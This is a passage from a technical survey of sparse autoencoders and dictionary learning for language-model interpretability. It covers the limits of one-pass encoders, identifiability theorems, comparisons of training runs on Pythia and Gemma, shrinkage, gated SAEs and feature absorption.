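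O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that a one-pass encoder cannot recover every sparse code, even when the dictionary D makes every code recoverable. Their proof is for ReLU, but a slight variation also covers TopK and JumpReLU. All three leave an active latent's score unchanged, so an active latent i returns wᵢ·x + bᵢ, where wᵢ is its row of the encoder matrix W. The activation x is a weighted sum of the active atoms. For the result to equal the coefficient zᵢ whatever the other coefficients are, wᵢ must have an inner product of 1 with its own atom and 0 with every atom that is ever active alongside it. If all pairs of atoms can occur together, WD must be the 4,096 × 4,096 identity matrix. This is impossible because x has only 768 dimensions, which limits the rank of WD to 768.

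O'Neill and colleagues stress that the proof is about the worst case, since it requires exact recovery of every sparse code. They also note that earlier theorems show one-pass encoders recovering most randomly drawn codes when their weights start near the true dictionary. Nor does the proof rule out exact recovery when an atom occurs with only a limited set of others. An encoder row of 768 numbers can be perpendicular to several hundred other atoms and still respond to its own, so it could in principle compute its atom's coefficient exactly if that atom only ever occurs with those.

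An encoder that relies on this will fail on new combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give an example with three features in two dimensions. The training data contain features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. To detect feature 1, the encoder has to respond to that feature's atom and ignore the second. These two requirements fix both of its free parameters, so it can't also ignore the third atom. Even SAEs trained on the correct codes failed on the new pair, while a solver that optimised each code separately recovered it.

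Even when the correct code is unique, choosing atoms by their inner products with the activation can give the wrong support. For example, suppose an activation is the sum of 40 random atoms out of 4,096 in 768 dimensions, each with a coefficient of 1. The interference on each atom's score has a typical size of √(40/768) ≈ 0.23. This is small next to 1, but with 4,056 inactive atoms, a few will score above 0.7, while a few of the active ones will score below it. TopK with k = 40 would therefore choose about four wrong atoms, although a good solver can find the correct code.

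To rule out such errors for every sparse combination, a linear map needs a number of dimensions that grows essentially with k², while a nonlinear solver needs a number that grows essentially with k, according to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026). Adding an offset and an activation function to the linear map hardly reduces the number. For a million features with 100 active, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that the linear map needs roughly 20,000 dimensions and the nonlinear solver 920, leaving out constant factors. Vompa shows that the k² growth comes from requiring the linear reading to work for every support at once. With random atoms and one fixed support, a number of dimensions proportional to k log m is enough for the linear reading to succeed with high probability.

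*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on a more modest goal, computing only the probability that a feature is on. In its model, each feature is on or off independently of the others, and the activation contains Gaussian noise. If an atom partly overlaps another, no function of a single projection wᵢ·x gives the right probability for every activation. The obstacle is explaining away, where evidence for one cause makes another less likely. If the grass is wet, a wet roof makes rain more likely and a sprinkler less likely. How strongly wet grass suggests a sprinkler therefore depends on whether the roof is wet, and one fixed weighted sum can't express that. The result covers ReLU and JumpReLU but not TopK, where whether a latent fires also depends on the scores of all other latents.

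### Encoders with several steps

In 2010, Gregor and LeCun proposed a compromise between a single pass and a full solver. A standard solver for the ℓ1 problem repeats the step

z ← σ(Sz + Wx),

with W = Dᵀ and S = I − DᵀD, up to a step size. The off-diagonal entries of S are the overlaps between atoms with their signs reversed, so Sz carries out explaining away. Gregor and LeCun learned S and W from data and ran only a few steps. If z starts at zero and the encoder stops after one step, S plays no part. With coefficients restricted to be nonnegative, this is exactly the ReLU encoder of an SAE, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) shows.

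At the point (2, 1), one pass of TopK with k = 2 gives a₁ the coefficient 2 instead of 1. Repeating the step with the unlearned S above changes the coefficient to 0.5, 1.5, 0.75 and then 1.25, gradually approaching 1. S is learned in order to reach 1 in fewer steps.

O'Neill and colleagues tested more powerful encoders on small artificial problems with 16 features, three of them active, in 8 dimensions. When they supplied the true dictionary, the codes from an encoder with a hidden layer correlated almost 10% better with the true codes than those from a one-pass encoder, and optimising each code individually did best. On GPT-2 Small, latents from the encoder with a hidden layer had a median interpretability score of 0.83, against about 0.6 for an ordinary SAE. However, iterative sparse coding also scored about 0.6, which they attributed to poor training. In tests by Heap and colleagues, scores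 of this kind did not distinguish trained networks from random ones, so they are weak evidence about which encoder's codes are more correct.

### Three changes tested on real activations

Nelson and colleagues combined a multistep encoder with two other changes. The first was to allow signed codes. Requiring coefficients to be nonnegative, as TopK and ReLU encoders do, can make an otherwise non-unique code unique. For example, three atoms spaced evenly around a circle have a spark of 3, but every point lies in just one of the three wedges between them and so has only one nonnegative code with at most two atoms. However, with nonnegative coefficients, a direction that the network uses both ways needs two opposite atoms. Nelson and colleagues cite Zhu and others, who found many such pairs in trained SAEs. Each pair wastes an atom and pushes coherence close to 1. Signed TopK, which Zhu and colleagues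 introduced as AbsTopK, keeps the k scores with the largest absolute values, along with their signs.

The second change was a penalty that pushes atoms likely to occur together closer to perpendicular. For each activation, it applies to the 2k latents with the largest scores. The third change was an encoder with five steps of the kind described above. The table shows the results of adding the changes one at a time. "Overlap" is again the overlap between the supports from two runs, and "difference" is the distance between the two runs' codes relative to the average length of a code. "Clustered" refers to artificial data whose true atoms form groups of similar directions.

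| Model | Overlap, random atoms | Overlap, clustered atoms | Overlap, Pythia-160M | Pythia overlap with matching pursuit | Difference, Pythia | Squared error, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.149 | 0.398 | 0.350 | 0.492 | 0.166 |
| Signed TopK | 0.487 | 0.393 | 0.631 | 0.398 | 0.212 | 0.177 |
| With penalty | 0.487 | 0.497 | 0.526 | 0.472 | 0.256 | 0.179 |
| With penalty and five steps | 0.997 | 0.873 | 0.375 | 0.343 | 0.297 | 0.148 |

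On Pythia-160M, signed codes alone gave the most agreement and the five-step encoder gave the least, although it had been very effective on artificial data. Results on activations from the vision model DINOv2 were similar, except that the penalty helped and gave the highest overlap, 0.585.

On Pythia, the five-step model is slightly worse than TopK when measured by overlap, but considerably better when measured by the distance between codes (0.297 against 0.492). The two measures can differ because overlap counts a tiny coefficient as much as a large one. The five-step runs probably differ mostly in their weakly active latents, which matters more to someone who reads the support as a list of the features present than to someone who cares about the main components.

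Poor conditioning of the atoms does not fully explain the gap between artificial and real data. Nelson and colleagues measured how far the atoms in these sets of 2k latents are from perpendicular, on average. Random directions would give 79/768 ≈ 0.103. On Pythia, the penalty lowered the value from 0.183 to 0.114, so by this measure the learned atoms were almost as well spread as random ones. Yet matching pursuit on those dictionaries reached an overlap of only 0.472, compared with 0.913 on artificial data with random atoms. The average can be low even when a few groups of atoms overlap badly, and a few may be enough to make the codes harder to recover. Real activations are also not exact sums of 40 atoms, so several codes may fit about equally well.

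In every Pythia comparison, codes from matching pursuit agreed less across training runs than codes from the trained encoders. This is odd if agreement reflects how well the codes are determined, because a careful solver should be at least as consistent as a crude encoder. The encoders may be consistent because they are simple. Where several codes fit almost equally well, two similar encoders may select the same one every time, while a solver's choice may change with small differences between the dictionaries. If so, the agreement of 0.631 for signed TopK shows that the encoders select codes consistently, not that the codes are unique. Searching for other supports with nearly the same error, with one dictionary fixed, would test uniqueness more directly than comparing training runs.

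Better agreement also didn't make the SAEs more useful on the benchmarks that Nelson and colleagues ran. All four models detected known concepts about equally well, with accuracies between 0.906 and 0.909. Plain TopK did best at removing spurious correlations, although that test sets latents to zero, which may suit nonnegative codes.

### Better inference needs a good dictionary

The effect of replacing only the encoder depends on the dictionary. Matching pursuit removed most of the disagreement between Nelson and colleagues' signed TopK runs on artificial data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced the SAE's encoder with an iterative ℓ1 solver on their own artificial data and saw no meaningful improvement in recovering the true codes. When they gave the same solver the true dictionary, it recovered the codes almost perfectly, with up to 10,000 features. A solver can remove interference between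 correct atoms, but it can't fix atoms that point in the wrong directions. This probably explains the difference, because Barin-Pacela and colleagues' SAEs had learned atoms with substantially wrong directions, while Nelson and colleagues' signed dictionaries agreed closely between runs.

Better inference brings moderate gains on language models. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that matching pursuit on frozen SAE dictionaries reduced reconstruction error by 15 to 25% relative to the trained encoders. The encoders therefore missed better codes, but this result does not show that the better codes were unique. Barin-Pacela and colleagues learned a dictionary with their iterative solver on Gemma-2-2B and used the codes for eight text-classification tasks. Average accuracy was 95.8%, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for a classifier on the raw activations. The tasks did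 not include new combinations of known concepts, where an iterative solver should have its largest advantage.

Vafaii and colleagues report a larger improvement on the same model. Their method infers each code iteratively and also changes how it trains the atoms, so that it does not learn rare features more slowly than common ones. With 524,288 latents, it scored 0.827 on a test of changing one attribute without disturbing others, while the best one-pass SAE with the same training budget scored 0.748. Iterative inference alone was not enough to beat the one-pass SAE, since another iterative method, which trained its atoms with a standard optimiser, scored 0.685.

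## When the dictionary can be recovered from data

So far the dictionary was known and only the code was in doubt. An SAE has to learn both from the activations alone. Theorems about this harder problem differ in what they promise:

- A uniqueness theorem guarantees that only the true dictionary, up to the order, sign and length of its atoms, explains the data with k active atoms per sample. It gives no way of finding that dictionary.
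- A local-optimum theorem guarantees that a training objective has a minimum at or near the true dictionary. Training may still settle in another minimum.
- An algorithmic theorem supplies a procedure that reaches the true dictionary.

### Uniqueness from intersecting subspaces

Suppose every code has two active atoms. Activations that use atoms 1 and 2 span one plane, and activations that use atoms 1 and 3 span another. The two planes meet in a line along atom 1, so enough samples to determine the planes also determine the atoms. The same reasoning works for codes with k > 2 active atoms, with k-dimensional subspaces in place of planes.

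Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved a theorem in 2006 on when the dictionary can be recovered from data. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, list its premises: exactly k active atoms in every code, a dictionary with spark above 2k, at least k + 1 samples for every possible support, and no accidental linear dependencies among the samples. The theorem assumes that any rival dictionary and its codes also meet these conditions, so it does not rule out rivals that don't.

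Hillar and Sommer removed the conditions on the rival dictionary. Their simplest proof uses a pigeonhole argument. If there are N possible supports and each occurs in kN samples, then at least k of the samples with a given support must also share a support when coded with the rival dictionary. The k rival atoms in that shared support then span the same subspace as the k true atoms, and a combinatorial lemma shows that if all the subspaces match, the atoms match too. With random coefficients, k + 1 samples per support are enough. Any method that reconstructs such data exactly with k active atoms has therefore found the true dictionary. But with 4,096 atoms and 40 active, k + 1 samples per support is about 10⁹⁸ in total, and the theorem applies only to noiseless data.

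### Minima at the true dictionary

Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, reduced the number of samples needed to roughly m log m by proving a weaker result. They looked for a dictionary that minimises the total ℓ1 norm of the codes while reconstructing the data exactly. If the true dictionary is square (as many atoms as dimensions) and its atoms overlap little enough, it is a local minimum of this problem with high probability. Their model assumes that each atom is active independently of the others, with Gaussian coefficients.

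*Sparse and spurious* (Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach, 2014) extended this to overcomplete dictionaries, noise and outliers (samples unrelated to the dictionary). It proved that the ℓ1-penalised objective that practitioners actually minimise has a local minimum close to the true dictionary. The distance between the two shrinks as the penalty λ does, but λ cannot be too small if there is noise. The coefficients of different active atoms must be uncorrelated, and so must their signs, but the coefficients need not be independent.

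### Algorithms that reach it

Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, gave what they believed to be the first efficient algorithm with a recovery guarantee, for square dictionaries without noise. The samples are the columns of a matrix X = DZ, where D is the d × d dictionary and Z contains the coefficients. Each row of Z lists one atom's coefficients across all samples, and most of them are zero. Because D is invertible, the rows of X span the same space as the rows of Z. Combining several rows of Z produces a vector with more nonzero entries, so the sparsest vectors in that space are the rows of Z. The algorithm searches for them by solving a series of linear programs. Spielman and colleagues prove that the factorization is unique with about d log d samples, and that the algorithm recovers it from about d² log² d samples if at most about √d atoms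 are active in each sample.

This approach does not work for overcomplete dictionaries. A row of Z lies in the row space of X only if some vector has an inner product of 1 with that row's atom and 0 with every other atom. As with one-pass encoders, such a vector cannot exist for every atom in an overcomplete dictionary.

Arora, Ge and Moitra handled the overcomplete case with noise in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2013). Their algorithm clusters samples that appear to share an atom and estimates the atom from the cluster. According to a comparison by Gribonval and colleagues, it tolerates up to min(1/(μ log d), m^(2/5)) active atoms per sample, ignoring constants. Agarwal and others used clustering only as a starting point, then alternated between updating the codes and updating the dictionary, which is close to standard practice. Their proof allows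 only about d^(1/9) active atoms per sample, or roughly two in 768 dimensions.

| Result | What it proves | Dictionary | Noise allowed | Samples, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein | Uniqueness, against rivals that meet the same conditions | Overcomplete | No | k + 1 per support |
| Hillar and Sommer | Uniqueness | Overcomplete | No | k + 1 per support |
| Gribonval and Schnass | Local minimum at the truth | Square | No | m log m |
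| Spielman and colleagues | Uniqueness | Square | No | d log d |
| Spielman and colleagues | Algorithm | Square | No | d² log² d |
| Arora, Ge and Moitra | Algorithm | Overcomplete | Yes | m²/k² + mk², times logarithms |
| Gribonval and colleagues | Local minimum near the truth | Overcomplete | Yes, and outliers | dm³ |

### The premises on language model activations

The theorems mostly share the same premises: the codes are sparse, their supports vary, the coefficients vary separately, the atoms overlap little, and there are enough samples. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-160M with 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions and 40 active at a time, and these SAEs allow a rough check of each premise.

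**Exact sparsity.** The theorem of Gribonval and colleagues holds only if the noise is at most a quarter of the smallest active coefficient. If 40 nearly perpendicular atoms make up an activation of length 1, the smallest coefficient is at most about 0.16, so the noise can have length at most 0.04. The reconstruction error was about 0.41, ten times this limit. Some of this error may be structure that a better SAE would capture, but the activations are not 40-sparse in the dictionaries that researchers can currently learn.

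**Varied supports.** Gribonval and colleagues assume that every set of k atoms is equally likely. Language breaks this assumption, since topics have their own vocabulary and specific concepts imply general ones. Recovering an atom only requires enough subspaces that intersect in that atom alone, so the training set doesn't need to contain all 10⁹⁶ supports, which would be impossible. Strict hierarchies prevent such intersections, as in Nelson and colleagues' theorem.

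Gribonval and colleagues' theorem assumes that the signs of two active coefficients are uncorrelated, meaning that the product of the signs averages zero. In a TopK or ReLU SAE, every active coefficient is positive, so this product is always 1. The theorem therefore does not apply to nonnegative codes, and neither do theorems that assume Gaussian or symmetric coefficients. Hillar and Sommer's theorem does apply, because they draw coefficients between 0 and 1.

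**Incoherent atoms.** One condition of Gribonval and colleagues' theorem is that the typical overlap between atoms, multiplied by 84 and by a measure of how overcomplete the dictionary is, must be below 1. For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, the Welch bound implies that this product is at least 9, even with a single active atom, so the theorem covers no dictionary of this shape. They suspect that the restriction on overcompleteness comes from their method of proof.

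A sample requirement on the order of dm³ comes to about 5 × 10¹³ samples, while Heap and colleagues trained most of their SAEs on 100 million tokens. The algorithmic theorems require far fewer samples. Leaving out constants, Arora, Ge and Moitra's bound is about 55 million, which is less than the number of tokens Heap and colleagues used.

Real activations fall outside the classical guarantees, mainly because of noise and overlap. Recovery may still be possible, since the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. However, these theorems are not a reason to trust a particular SAE.

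### Perfect reconstruction without a true feature

In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) analysed SAEs under assumptions that favour them. They assumed that activations are exact sums of nonnegative, independent features whose directions overlap only slightly, and that these features are so rare that almost every nonzero activation contains just one. The loss then reduces to a sum of separate terms, one for each feature.

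An SAE has zero loss in this model exactly when it reconstructs every feature that appears alone. The true dictionary comes close to this, but other dictionaries can do it perfectly. For example, let the true features be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and give a ReLU SAE three latents with the atoms (1, 1)/√2, (1, −1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, which also serve as encoder weights. At (1, 0), the first two latents fire at 0.71 each and their weighted atoms add up to (1, 0). At (0, 1), the first and third latents reconstruct the feature in the same way. Reconstruction is perfect, although every atom is 45 degrees from the nearest true feature. Tang and colleagues found a similar case in training, where the SAE recovered none of the four true features.

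However, the SAE in this example uses two latents when one would be enough. With TopK and k = 1, it would have to build each feature from a single atom, so that atom would have to point along the feature. The loss in Tang and colleagues' theorem measures only reconstruction, so the ambiguity depends on allowing the SAE more active latents than there are active features.

Their benchmark supports this reading. It has 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, with about ten features active at a time, and the SAEs have 16,000 latents. The ReLU SAE activated 2,787 latents per sample and the JumpReLU SAE activated 1,572, and neither recovered any features. The TopK SAE activated 54 and recovered 84.9% of the features.

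Tang and colleagues also show that training can stall. Suppose one latent fires for two perpendicular features and reconstructs both as their average, while a second latent never fires. As long as the same latents fire for the same features, changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't lower the loss. They prove that such points exist for every realisable way of dividing the features among latents that gives at least one latent two or more features. Training may still get past these points, because changing the encoder and decoder together may lower the loss. Restarting latents that never fire is a common remedy, and it lowered the final loss of an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B.

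Their remedy, feature anchoring, adds a penalty that ties some latents to directions known in advance. On the benchmark, it raised recovery from 84.9% to 87.6% for TopK and from 84.8% to 89.4% for BatchTopK. BatchTopK applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch instead of each sample. Part of such a gain is automatic, because anchoring gives the SAE some of the directions it is meant to recover.

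The effect looked much larger on image embeddings from the vision-language model CLIP. Tang and colleagues treated the average embedding of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as a true feature and anchored 30 of them. Recovery with TopK rose from 0% to 24.1%, and the average cosine similarity between a class and its best-matching latent rose from 0.52 to 0.85. Only 3% of the classes were anchored, so most of the recovered classes were not. These may have matched because class averages resemble one another, so that one anchor lies close to many of them. Counting how many classes the 30 anchors match without any training would test this. It is also unclear whether CLIP uses class averages as features.

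### Features that shrink or vanish

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived an exact solution for a simplified SAE that has no offsets or sparsity penalty and uses the same weights for encoding and decoding. They assume that the features are nonnegative and independent, and that features sharing dimensions form opposite pairs or regular polygons. Under these conditions, one optimal SAE uses the true dictionary as its weights, but it does not necessarily return the true code.

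The first example has atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with coefficients 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The last two nearly cancel, leaving an activation of (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE returns coefficients of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest feature's coefficient has shrunk to a fifth of its true value and is now smaller than that of a weaker feature. The second example has three atoms spaced evenly around a circle, with coefficients 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0, so it misses two of the three features.

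Cui and colleagues attribute both failures to SAEs, but the examples differ. In the first, the SAE reconstructs the activation perfectly with fewer atoms than the true code uses. The network has already discarded the information, so no sparse method could recover it. In the second, the sparsest exact nonnegative code is 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so a better encoder would find the second feature, though still at the wrong strength.

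They also prove that the problem disappears as features become extremely rare, because features then almost always appear alone and don't interfere with each other. In that limit the true dictionary is optimal, and it is the only optimum if the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features. Pythia-160M's activations are far from this limit, since 40 latents still leave a large error. The theorem also requires that no two atoms have a positive cosine. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can satisfy this, or 1,536 in 768 dimensions, so the theorem does not cover heavily overcomplete dictionaries.

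To improve recovery when features are less rare, Cui and colleagues give more weight to reconstruction errors in dimensions that seem to carry fewer features, using variance as a proxy. On Pythia-160M, with TopK and 32 active latents, this reweighting raised automated interpretability scores by an average of 3.8 percentage points across 12 layers. The largest gain was from 74.6% to 81.5%. Given Heap and colleagues' results, this is only weak evidence that the reweighted SAE recovers more true features. On artificial data, where the true codes are known, reweighting did reduce the error in the codes when many features were active.

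### A training rule with a recovery proof

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2026) proved recovery for an actual SAE training procedure. The procedure, called bias adaptation, is based on the idea that a latent that has learned a feature should fire as often as the feature occurs. It gives each latent a target frequency, then lowers the latent's offset when it fires too often and raises the offset when it hardly fires.

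The proof makes these assumptions about the data:

- Each activation is an exact sum of a fixed small number s of features, with nonnegative coefficients.
- The feature directions are random Gaussian vectors.
- Any two features occur together only rarely.
- All features are about equally frequent.

The procedure in the proof is also simpler than the practical one. All latents share one fixed offset, and their outputs are too small to affect one another's training. If the target frequency p is in the right range, then with high probability each feature has at least one latent that converges to it within a constant number of steps. The range starts at about the frequency of the features, and its upper limit falls as the network packs more features into each dimension.

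The SAE must be very wide, with roughly p^(−s) latents for every feature. With 1,000 features, three active at a time and p = 1%, this is a million latents per feature, or a billion in total. With 40 active features, it would be 10⁸⁰ per feature. The theorem also does not restrict what the remaining latents learn. It guarantees that the true features are somewhere in the dictionary, but someone reading the dictionary could not tell which latents they are.

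The practical version, group bias adaptation, divides the latents into groups with different target frequencies so it can find both common and rare features. Chen and colleagues tested it on artificial data with 128 features in 42 dimensions, where half the samples had three active features and half had 20. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it. Group bias adaptation recovered all 128 features. TopK recovered 98.4% with k = 20, but only 24.2% with k = 30 and 23.4% with k = 50, which is further evidence that allowing too many active latents damages the dictionary. Group bias adaptation also depends on its settings, and with badly chosen target frequencies it recovered only 3.9%.

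### Agreement between training runs

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers often check whether SAEs with different random starts learn the same atoms. Chen and colleagues trained SAEs with 66,000 latents on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using six random starts for each method. On average, only 0.32% of TopK latents matched a latent from another run with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Group bias adaptation reached 0.37%, or about 240 latents. Among the 10% of latents with the highest peak activations, the shares were 3.2% for TopK and 3.7% for group bias adaptation, so nearly all the reproducible latents were in this group. SAEs with an ℓ1 penalty were more consistent across runs than both other methods under most ways of selecting latents.

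In *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose had already reported that TopK is sensitive to the random start. Nelson and colleagues' TopK SAEs agreed much better, but they had far fewer latents and came from a different model. Agreement figures mean little without the dictionary size and matching threshold.

Some researchers have looked for conditions that would guarantee agreement. Wang and colleagues describe a result by Song and others (2025): if a TopK SAE reconstructs perfectly and its encoder recovers every k-sparse code from the decoder's output, then the spark exceeds 2k and the features are unique. But O'Neill and colleagues proved a limit on one-pass encoders, so the recovery condition can hold at most for the codes that actually occur.

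Wang and colleagues tried to give the latents a fixed order. Their ordered SAE reconstructs each activation from only the first ℓ latents, for many values of ℓ, which moves the most useful latents to the front. They state a theorem that every global minimum of the averaged loss is the true dictionary in order of frequency, provided that the spark exceeds 2k and the codes are nonnegative. The proof relies on a lemma that minimising the averaged loss also minimises the loss with all latents in use, but the lemma fails when atoms overlap strongly. Suppose two atoms have a cosine of 0.9, and each occurs alone in half the samples with a coefficient of 1. The true dictionary has a mean squared error of 0.5 with one latent and 0 with two, which averages 0.25. If the first latent instead points midway between the atoms and fires on every sample, the error is 0.05 with either one latent or two, so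 the average is lower than the true dictionary's.

Ordering still helped on artificial data with 100 atoms in 80 dimensions and five active. The table gives average cosines between matched atoms.

| SAE | Between two runs | With the true dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.572 | 0.479 |
| Ordered | 0.664 | 0.814 |

Atoms from different runs of the ordinary SAE were more similar to each other than to the true atoms. If two runs made unrelated errors, the cosine between their atoms would be roughly the product of their cosines with the true atoms. For the ordered SAEs, this product is 0.66, almost exactly the observed agreement between runs. For the ordinary SAEs, it is only 0.23, so most of their agreement probably came from shared errors.

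The advantage was less clear elsewhere. In a second artificial test, ordered SAEs were about as consistent as the alternatives. On Gemma-2-2B, their first thousand or so latents were more consistent between runs than those of Matryoshka SAEs, which apply the same idea to a few nested groups of latents. Over the whole dictionary, however, ordered SAEs were less consistent than Matryoshka SAEs.

Agreement between runs can therefore come from the method as well as from the data. Principal component analysis is an extreme case. It returns the same directions every time, apart from their signs, as long as the variances along them differ. But those directions are always perpendicular, so they cannot match a set of overlapping features.

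If a network has more features than the SAE has latents, two runs can find different sets of true features, so disagreement between runs does not prove that the atoms are wrong. Agreement is necessary only for the stronger claim that an SAE has recovered the complete dictionary.

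## What flat sparsity does to related features

Even a perfect solver with unlimited data might not recover a network's features, because the dictionary with the lowest loss can differ from the true one. Merging features that occur together lowers both the ℓ1 norm and the ℓ0 count, and the ℓ1 penalty also shrinks the coefficients.

### Shrinkage and its remedies

Shrinkage by a fixed λ removes a larger fraction of small coefficients than of large ones. A coefficient that should be 10λ loses a tenth of its value, and one that should be 2λ loses half. Weak features therefore look even weaker next to strong ones, which matters when ranking features by strength. When atoms overlap, the loss also depends on which other atoms are active. If two active atoms have a cosine of 0.71 and positive coefficients, each coefficient shrinks by 0.59λ, so adding λ back to each would overcorrect.

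A better correction keeps the support and refits the coefficients without the penalty. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) used this to test for shrinkage. Refitting closed 91% of the reconstruction gap of an SAE trained with an ℓ1 penalty and raised its coefficients by nearly a quarter on average. Refitting a TopK SAE also improved reconstruction somewhat but left the average coefficient unchanged, as expected, since TopK does not penalize coefficient size. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) builds the correction into dictionary learning. An ℓ1 solver selects the atoms, and a refit sets their coefficients before the atoms are updated.

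Refitting can't repair everything, because the penalty also affects which directions the SAE learns. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues make this point in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Their gated SAE separates the encoder's two jobs, deciding which latents are active and estimating how strongly:

z = 1[π(x) > 0] · ReLU(W′x + b′), with π(x) = Wx + b.

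The first factor is a gate that is either 0 or 1, and the second sets the coefficient. The ℓ1 penalty applies only to the positive part of π(x), so it doesn't shrink the coefficients. Because a step function passes no gradient, another loss term trains the gate by penalizing the error in reconstructing the activation from the positive part of π(x). The rows of W′ are rescaled copies of the rows of W, so the encoder is equivalent to a JumpReLU.

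On models with up to 7 billion parameters, gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs for comparable reconstruction. Their reconstructions were about the right length, while those of ordinary SAEs were too short and got shorter as λ rose. Human raters found the latents of both kinds similarly interpretable. Gated SAEs have since become a common baseline, according to *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

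### Dog and labrador

Correcting shrinkage doesn't prevent features from merging. Suppose a network represents "dog" and "labrador" as perpendicular unit vectors a and b. Every labrador is a dog, so a labrador token has the activation a + b, while a token for any other dog has the activation a.

The faithful dictionary has the atoms a and b, and its code for a labrador has an ℓ1 norm of 1 + 1 = 2. Another dictionary has the atoms a and (a + b)/√2. It codes a labrador with the merged atom alone, which gives an ℓ1 norm of √2 ≈ 1.41. The codes for other dogs have a norm of 1 in both dictionaries, and both can reconstruct every token exactly. The merged dictionary therefore has a lower average ℓ1 norm, however rare labradors are. Its average ℓ0 count is also lower, since a labrador needs one active atom instead of two. TopK and JumpReLU avoid shrinkage but still create this incentive to merge.

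A one-pass encoder can compute the merged code exactly, using the row a − b for the first latent and √2·b for the second. A perfect solver would also choose this code, so the encoder is not the cause. Someone reading the SAE would find a latent that fires on poodles and terriers but not on labradors. This is feature absorption, because the labrador latent now includes the "dog" direction.

Absorption can also be partial. If the activation is a + 0.5b, the merged dictionary codes it with 0.5 on a and 0.71 on the merged atom. The dog latent fires at half strength rather than not at all, and the ℓ1 norm is 1.21 instead of 1.5.

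The merged dictionary can have a lower loss than the faithful one even when the hierarchy isn't strict and the "labrador" direction sometimes occurs without "dog", for instance in text about the Canadian region. With nonnegative codes and λ = 0.1, its loss is lower as long as "labrador" occurs without "dog" less than about a quarter as often as the two occur together.

### Absorption in a language model

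Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this failure in *A is for Absorption*. They first trained an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features. The SAE recovered all four when the features occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, more general one, the SAE learned the merged atom, and the general feature's latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was on. The other two features were unaffected.

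Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a language model using a word's first letter, a feature whose correct value they knew for every token. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict this letter from the activations of Gemma-2-2B, then compared the probes with SAE latents. In one SAE, a latent fired on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word fired instead. The "short" latent's atom had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but the latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

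The model also used this contribution. Setting the "short" latent to zero hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than zeroing any other latent. The effect disappeared when the part of that latent's atom along the probe's direction was removed first.

Chanin and colleagues counted a token as absorbed only if it met three conditions:

- The probe identified the letter correctly.
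- All the main latents for that letter were silent.
- One other latent, aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the model's answer.

Every SAE in the study showed absorption, including hundreds of JumpReLU SAEs and a smaller number with TopK or an ℓ1 penalty. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it misses partial cases and those where several latents share the direction. It also covers only spelling, so it doesn't show how common absorption is among concepts such as animals and breeds.

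Chanin and colleagues also found feature splitting, such as separate latents for capital and lower-case L. Splitting is less of a problem than absorption because both latents are easy to find and together cover the letter. Absorption leaves exceptions that someone looking only at a latent's strongest examples would miss. They suggest group or tree penalties as possible remedies.

### Dorrell's condition on pairs of latents

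Dorrell shows that the dog and labrador example is part of a general rule. The analysis concerns ideal dictionary learning, with no encoder. It minimises the average of

‖x − Dz − c‖² + 2λ‖z‖₁

over the dictionary, the offset c and the codes, with nonnegative coefficients and atoms of length one. At an optimum, no small change can lower the loss. Testing one particular change gives a condition on every pair of latents.

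Take latents i and j, whose atoms have the cosine cos θ, and a tiny number ε.

1. Subtract εzⱼ from zᵢ on every input, and add ε times atom i to atom j. The two changes cancel, so the reconstruction stays the same.
2. The subtraction lowers the average ℓ1 norm by ε times the mean of zⱼ. The new atom j has length 1 + ε cos θ, and scaling it back to one raises zⱼ by the same factor. The net saving is ε(1 − cos θ) times the mean of zⱼ.
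3. If latent j is ever on while latent i is off, the subtraction makes zᵢ negative, which the problem forbids. Let M be the largest value of zⱼ on inputs where latent i is off. Adding εM to zᵢ on every input fixes this, and the offset c can cancel the effect on the reconstruction. The fix raises the ℓ1 norm by εM.

At an optimum, the cost must be at least as large as the saving:

M / mean(zⱼ) ≥ 1 − cos θ.

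The opposite change, adding εzⱼ to zᵢ, gives a second condition, which always holds if the two latents are sometimes off together. Dorrell's full condition covers all latents at once. For each latent i, the list of values 1 − cos θ for the other latents must lie in the convex hull (the set of all weighted averages) of those latents' codes on inputs where latent i is off, with each coefficient in those codes divided by its mean.

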